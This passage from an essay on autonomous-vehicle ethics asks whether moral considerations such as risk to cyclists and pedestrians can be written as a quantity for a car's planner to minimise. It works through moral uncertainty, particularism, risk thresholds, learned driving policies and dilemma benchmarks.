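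Britain has since used workshops to help define the "careful and competent" driver in its new law. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert and sorted crash scenarios. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information that came straight from manufacturers. Many drivers thought that most people drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers disagreed and said they feel unsafe on the road.

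A national average could easily hide that last difference, which matters most to pedestrians. A few dozen people in a village hall have no more right to decide for everyone else than the people behind a million clicks. But they can give reasons, which ministers can accept or answer in public.

The participants described good driving as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and using common sense, and seldom mentioned casualty statistics. The researchers recommended that the government turn the standard into concrete, measurable criteria. That would require defining "common sense" in terms that engineers can program and inspectors can test.

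## Whether moral considerations can be written as a quantity to minimise

Some philosophers doubt that engineers could ever express common sense as a quantity to minimise. A motion planner needs a number for every path, and people who say that ethics can't become a number may be making any of three objections, each needing its own answer. The first is that moral values have no common scale. The second is that good judgement depends too much on circumstances for anyone to write it down. The third is that acting rightly requires acting for the right reason, and a car could behave exactly like a good driver without having any reasons.

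### Betting on moral theories

Values are incommensurable if nobody can measure them on a common scale. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim raised this problem for self-driving cars in a 2017 book chapter, *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty*. Ganesh reports their view that the trolley problem can't settle the dispute between Kantian and consequentialist ethics, because they involve different kinds of moral value. A programmer still has to finish the software, even without knowing which theory is right.

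Bhargava and Kim proposed treating the choice as a bet, as Blaise Pascal did with belief in God, by asking how likely each moral theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. For the stakes, they used a ranking method by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Each outcome gets a number, including the car hitting a child, an animal or a cyclist in a helmet, or destroying itself to save others. A calculation then picks the best option. They also imagined manufacturers offering customers a "moral navigation system" with a menu of settings.

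In an invented example, a car is heading for two people and could swerve into a third, who is otherwise safe. The programmer thinks it 60% likely that only the number of deaths matters, in which case swerving is better by one life. She thinks it 40% likely that killing a safe person is as bad as letting five people die, in which case swerving is worse by three. The expected value of swerving is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the car stays on course. If she were 80% confident in the first theory, the expected value would be +0.2 and the car would swerve.

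This works only if a death counts for the same amount on both theories. If she divided all the duty-based figures by five, the first result would become +0.36 and the car would swerve. Neither theory determines whether she should do that, so she has to choose the common scale herself. A duty with no exceptions causes a worse problem, because its stakes are infinite and even a 1% chance that it is correct outweighs everything else, as the chance of heaven does in Pascal's wager.

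*Computer Says I Don't Know* presents another approach, developed by Kyle Bogosian in 2017, as a way around incommensurability. It treats the problem as a vote among moral theories, weighted by the programmer's confidence in each. But if the votes include only each theory's order of preference, a theory with 51% of the programmer's confidence always beats a single rival, however terrible the result is by the rival's standards.

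People often compare things that have no common unit, such as two careers. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. If two paths past a cyclist were equally good, shortening one by a tenth of a second would make it better. If that change seems too small to decide between them, the paths weren't equal. A cost function can't represent parity, because it either scores two options equally or gives one a lower score.

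That limits what the scores mean, but the car still has to take one path. Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason for it. The people who set a car's weights could do this on the car's behalf, provided they presented the weights as their decision and not as a measurement.

### Judgement without a rulebook

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of rules can capture a reasonable adult's moral outlook. However subtle the rules are, he argued, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them.

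Suppose an engineer programs a car to wait behind any cyclist it can't pass with 1.5 metres to spare. A cyclist on a narrow lane pulls onto the verge, stops and waves the car past, but the car would have only 1.3 metres, so it keeps waiting. The engineer adds an exception for waving. Then a child on a bicycle waves to a friend across the road. The engineer can add another exception, but on McDowell's view she recognises what each case requires before she has a rule for it.

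McDowell also argued from hard cases, as the course handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) explains. In such a case, two people may run out of reasons and be left saying "You just don't see it." If moral judgement were deduction from principles, a cleverer person could work out the answer, and the case wouldn't really be hard. McDowell concluded that people facing genuinely hard cases are doing something other than applying rules. A defender of rules could answer that the principles are incomplete, or that two of them conflict and nobody has yet decided which takes priority.

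Jonathan Dancy went further with particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is usually considerate, but on a road with two lanes in each direction, it can draw her into the path of an overtaking car. A planner that gave a fixed bonus for stopping would get the second case wrong. But danger to the pedestrian counts against an action in both cases, and only the effect of stopping has changed. The example is therefore an objection to a list of good driving habits, but a much weaker one to a cost function whose main term is harm.

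Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used McDowell and Dancy to argue against autonomous weapons. They argued that a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement could be reduced to instructions. Since it can't be, no weapon will ever exercise it, however advanced its software. They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and carry out decisions more reliably, and they think any advantage of self-driving cars comes from this and not from better moral judgement.

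The first step is weak because a program can learn from examples that nobody has turned into principles. The view being criticised is also a rather easy target. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy, and even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that no rule of conduct is free of exceptions.

### The racist soldier

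Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue, in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, that deploying an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if its moral decisions were as good as a person's, because it can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare it to a racist soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most people would object to sending him to fight. The three philosophers regard this as a strong objection, but think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

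*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons either. A machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to a soldier who will probably act for the right one. The reply works at least as well for cars. One driver gives a cyclist plenty of room because he cares about her, and another because he fears a fine. The first driver deserves more credit, but the cyclist is equally safe with both, and with a car that has no motives but gives her the same room.

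A driver's reasons start to matter to a cyclist when the circumstances change, since a driver who leaves room for fear of a fine may pass much closer where there are no police. Software can fail in a similar way. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that has only ever seen red apples and might take a green one for a pear. A car that always leaves cyclists enough room might be responding to the painted cycle lane, and could pass much too close on a road without one. Tests wouldn't reveal this unless they included such roads. Engineers can therefore investigate this part of the objection as a practical problem, without deciding whether a machine has reasons.

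### The price of thirty seconds

Defenders of optimisation can reply to all three objections that any moving car already trades risk against time. Suppose a car takes 90 seconds to drive a one-kilometre street at 40 km/h and 120 seconds at 30 km/h, and that its chance of killing a pedestrian is three in a billion per trip at the higher speed and one in a billion at the lower. Over 500 million trips, driving at the higher speed kills one more person and saves 15 billion seconds, or about 475 years, of travelling time.

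A company that sets the speed at 40 is acting as if preventing a death were worth at most 475 years of other people's time, and one that sets it at 30 is acting as if it were worth at least that much. This is true even if the company has never thought of the figure, and even if its engineers refuse on principle to put a value on life, because they still have to choose a speed.

This reply relies on mathematical results called representation theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, if judgements about which options are permissible meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. One condition is that a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed.

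A car's choices may be inconsistent, in which case no single exchange rate fits them. Suppose the same car drives slowly on a second street, where slowing down adds 900 years of travelling time for each life saved. If the company slowed the car on the first street and sped it up on the second, it could save a life on one and lose a life on the other, while reducing total travelling time by 425 years. The company may have a good reason not to, such as a school on the second street. But if it had written its weights down, it would be more likely to notice the discrepancy and have to explain it.

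### One in a million

Someone who rejects exchange rates might prefer an absolute duty not to endanger pedestrians. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how any duty that outweighs all benefits could deal with uncertainty. A ban on every risk would keep the car parked, as in the freezing robot problem. A ban only on certain harm would almost never apply, because almost nothing on a road is certain. The remaining option is to ban risks above a threshold, such as a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

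The threshold lets the car move, but it still involves trading safety against delay. Somebody who sets the limit at one in a million rather than half that has decided that the extra safety isn't worth the extra delay. The planner still has to decide whether saving five seconds justifies a risk of 0.9 in a million, which is within the limit. It can't accept a risk of 1.1 in a million for any benefit, even if the passenger is having a heart attack.

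Safe manoeuvres can also add up to a forbidden one. If a car runs an independent risk p of hitting somebody in each of two manoeuvres, its chance of hitting at least one person is

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$$

If p is 0.6 in a million, each manoeuvre passes the test, but the two together carry a risk of almost 1.2 in a million and fail it.

| Manoeuvre | Risk, in millionths | Within a limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
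| Overtaking a cyclist | 0.6 | Yes |
| Passing a pedestrian further on | 0.6 | Yes |
| Both, counting the total risk | 1.2 | No |
| Both, counting each person separately | 0.6 each | Yes |
| Overtaking the same cyclist twice | 1.2 to her | No |

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this point in 2006 with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can prevent it only by shooting the skier. He may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and a skier is innocent if he doesn't know what he is about to cause. The marksman isn't sure whether either skier knows. The chance that each skier is innocent may be just low enough to permit shooting him, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high to permit shooting both. The marksman is then permitted to take each shot but forbidden to take both. Judging each shot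 separately would let him kill the skiers with two bullets, but he still couldn't kill them with one bullet that hits both.

Ronen Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each person separately, as it does in the Munich planner. That deals with the case in the fourth row of the table but not the one in the last row, which is common in cities, where a cyclist often catches up with a car at every red light. Huemer adds that a limit per person can favour the more dangerous option. Suppose one path exposes a single pedestrian to a risk of 1.1 in a million, and another exposes fifty people at a bus stop to a risk of 0.9 in a million each. The rule forbids the first path and permits the second, even though the second is about forty times as likely to hurt somebody.

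An engineer could set the limit per journey or per year, but a car that used up its allowance would have to stay parked until the next period began. Another solution is to turn the duty into a very high penalty, as engineers usually do when every path exceeds a limit. In one version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, saving lives can never add more than 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving enough lives can then justify a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person, but no number of lives justifies a certain killing, so in this sense even an absolute prohibition can become part of a quantity to maximise.

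### What a function doesn't justify

Philosophers call this kind of translation consequentializing. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as pairing a theory about duties with a ranking of outcomes that yields the same, or nearly the same, verdicts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* reports that several philosophers think every plausible theory has such a counterpart, though Campbell Brown has argued that some don't. The more important question, according to the article, is whether anyone should make the translation even where it is possible.

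A critic can accept that moral considerations can be written as a function to minimise and still object that a function describing someone's conduct doesn't justify it. A man who speeds past a school every morning to get to work on time is trading risk against time, and a mathematician could calculate how much risk he takes to save each minute. Even if the calculation were flawless, he would still be driving recklessly. Defenders of optimisation are right that every moving car implies a trade-off between risk and time, but this doesn't show that the trade-off is a good one.

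The figure of 475 years is the sum of 500 million savings of half a minute, and a justification would have to address setting that sum against one death. Many contractualists, who ask what rules each person could reasonably reject, don't allow small benefits to many people to outweigh a far greater loss to one. Yet beforehand, each of those people might gladly accept an extra two-in-a-billion chance of dying for quicker journeys. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the rule by the prospects it gives everyone in advance or by what finally happens to the person who dies.

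Sven Ove Hansson suggests a test that doesn't rely on the total. He thinks it acceptable to expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risk to a pedestrian might pass this test if she also rides in the cars or they make her street safer, but it might fail if she walks beside a fast road that she never uses. The planner's score for a path doesn't show whether she benefits.

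The defensible version of the claim is that people can write moral considerations as a quantity to minimise, though doing so imposes some arbitrary precision where options are on a par. But the quantity can't justify its own use, and the people who chose it owe a justification to everyone it puts at risk. This conclusion is weaker than Sparrow's about moral judgement or Winch's about individual decisions, and it doesn't depend on either of them being right.

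### When nobody writes the weight

Much of this argument seems not to apply to a car that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. Nobody lists rules for it, so McDowell's objection to codes is weaker here. Ganesh compares this kind of learning to casuistry, in which people judge a new case by its likeness to earlier cases they already agree on. The comparison overrates recordings of traffic, which show what drivers did, including speeding and looking at their phones, whether or not anybody would agree that they should have.

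The car is also still the product of minimising something. In a simplified version, training adjusts the network to reduce its average error:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-h_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the gap that the human driver left beside a cyclist in recording i, $g_i$ is the gap that the network would leave, and N is the number of recordings. If the human left 1.5 metres, a network that leaves 1 metre and a network that leaves 2 metres both have an error of 0.25, though only the first puts the cyclist in more danger than the human did.

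Rare events count for very little in this average. If a child runs into the road in one recording out of 10,000 and the network's position is wrong by 2 metres, that adds 0.0004 to the average squared error. Being wrong by 2 centimetres in every recording would add the same amount. Engineers can correct this by giving more weight to dangerous recordings or to errors that bring the car closer to people, but they are then writing moral weights again, in the training program instead of the planner.

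Mbrice and colleagues, for example, trained their prototype, the Ethical Decision Head, on human feedback from two raters because they think ethical preferences resist formal specification. But their training reward gives the learned preferences a weight of 0.7 and hand-written safety rules a weight of 0.3, and neither weight came from the raters. A Brookings paper makes the broader point that many design choices in how self-driving cars learn matter more morally than the trolley problem does.

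Learning from recordings therefore makes the exchange rate harder to find but doesn't remove it. A company can still estimate it by simulating thousands of encounters with cyclists and measuring the car's speed and the gap it leaves. This would show what the car does, though not which features of the scene it responds to. If the company releases the car, it has accepted the result, and it can't defend a narrow gap by saying that the network learned it from other drivers.

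### Dilemmas as an exam

LaCroix argues that it is a category mistake to try to show that a learned system is ethical by testing it on dilemmas. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it, such as photographs with correct labels. If the Moral Machine's data serves as the benchmark, the "correct label" is the outcome that most visitors preferred, so the score measures agreement with average opinion, which LaCroix calls a proxy for moral facts.

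He also thinks dilemmas are the wrong material for an exam because they are designed to have no right answers. Foot's comparison can establish at most that, if a reader shares her intuitions, the distinction between positive and negative duties may explain them. A reader with different intuitions hasn't given a wrong answer.

One reply is that there may be no moral facts, in which case public opinion is the best available standard. LaCroix grants that this may be true but thinks it is beside the point, because researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. He worries that companies could likewise call a car ethical because it scores well on a standard set of trolley cases.

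LaCroix overstates the lack of right answers. Everyone Thomson asked agreed that the surgeon may not cut up his patient, and few people would defend a car that hit a child to avoid scratching its paint. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could validate a machine if somebody had first established which moral theory was correct. But dilemmas can test whether a machine follows a given set of rules without anyone establishing that. Mbrice and colleagues scored their program against a utilitarian codebook, and the score fairly measures how well it follows the codebook, whether or not utilitarianism is correct. Inspectors could similarly use cases with uncontroversial answers to check that a car obeys rules that a legislature has already justified in public. They could reasonably refuse a permit to a car that failed, but a pass wouldn't show that the car's weights were fair to the people outside it.
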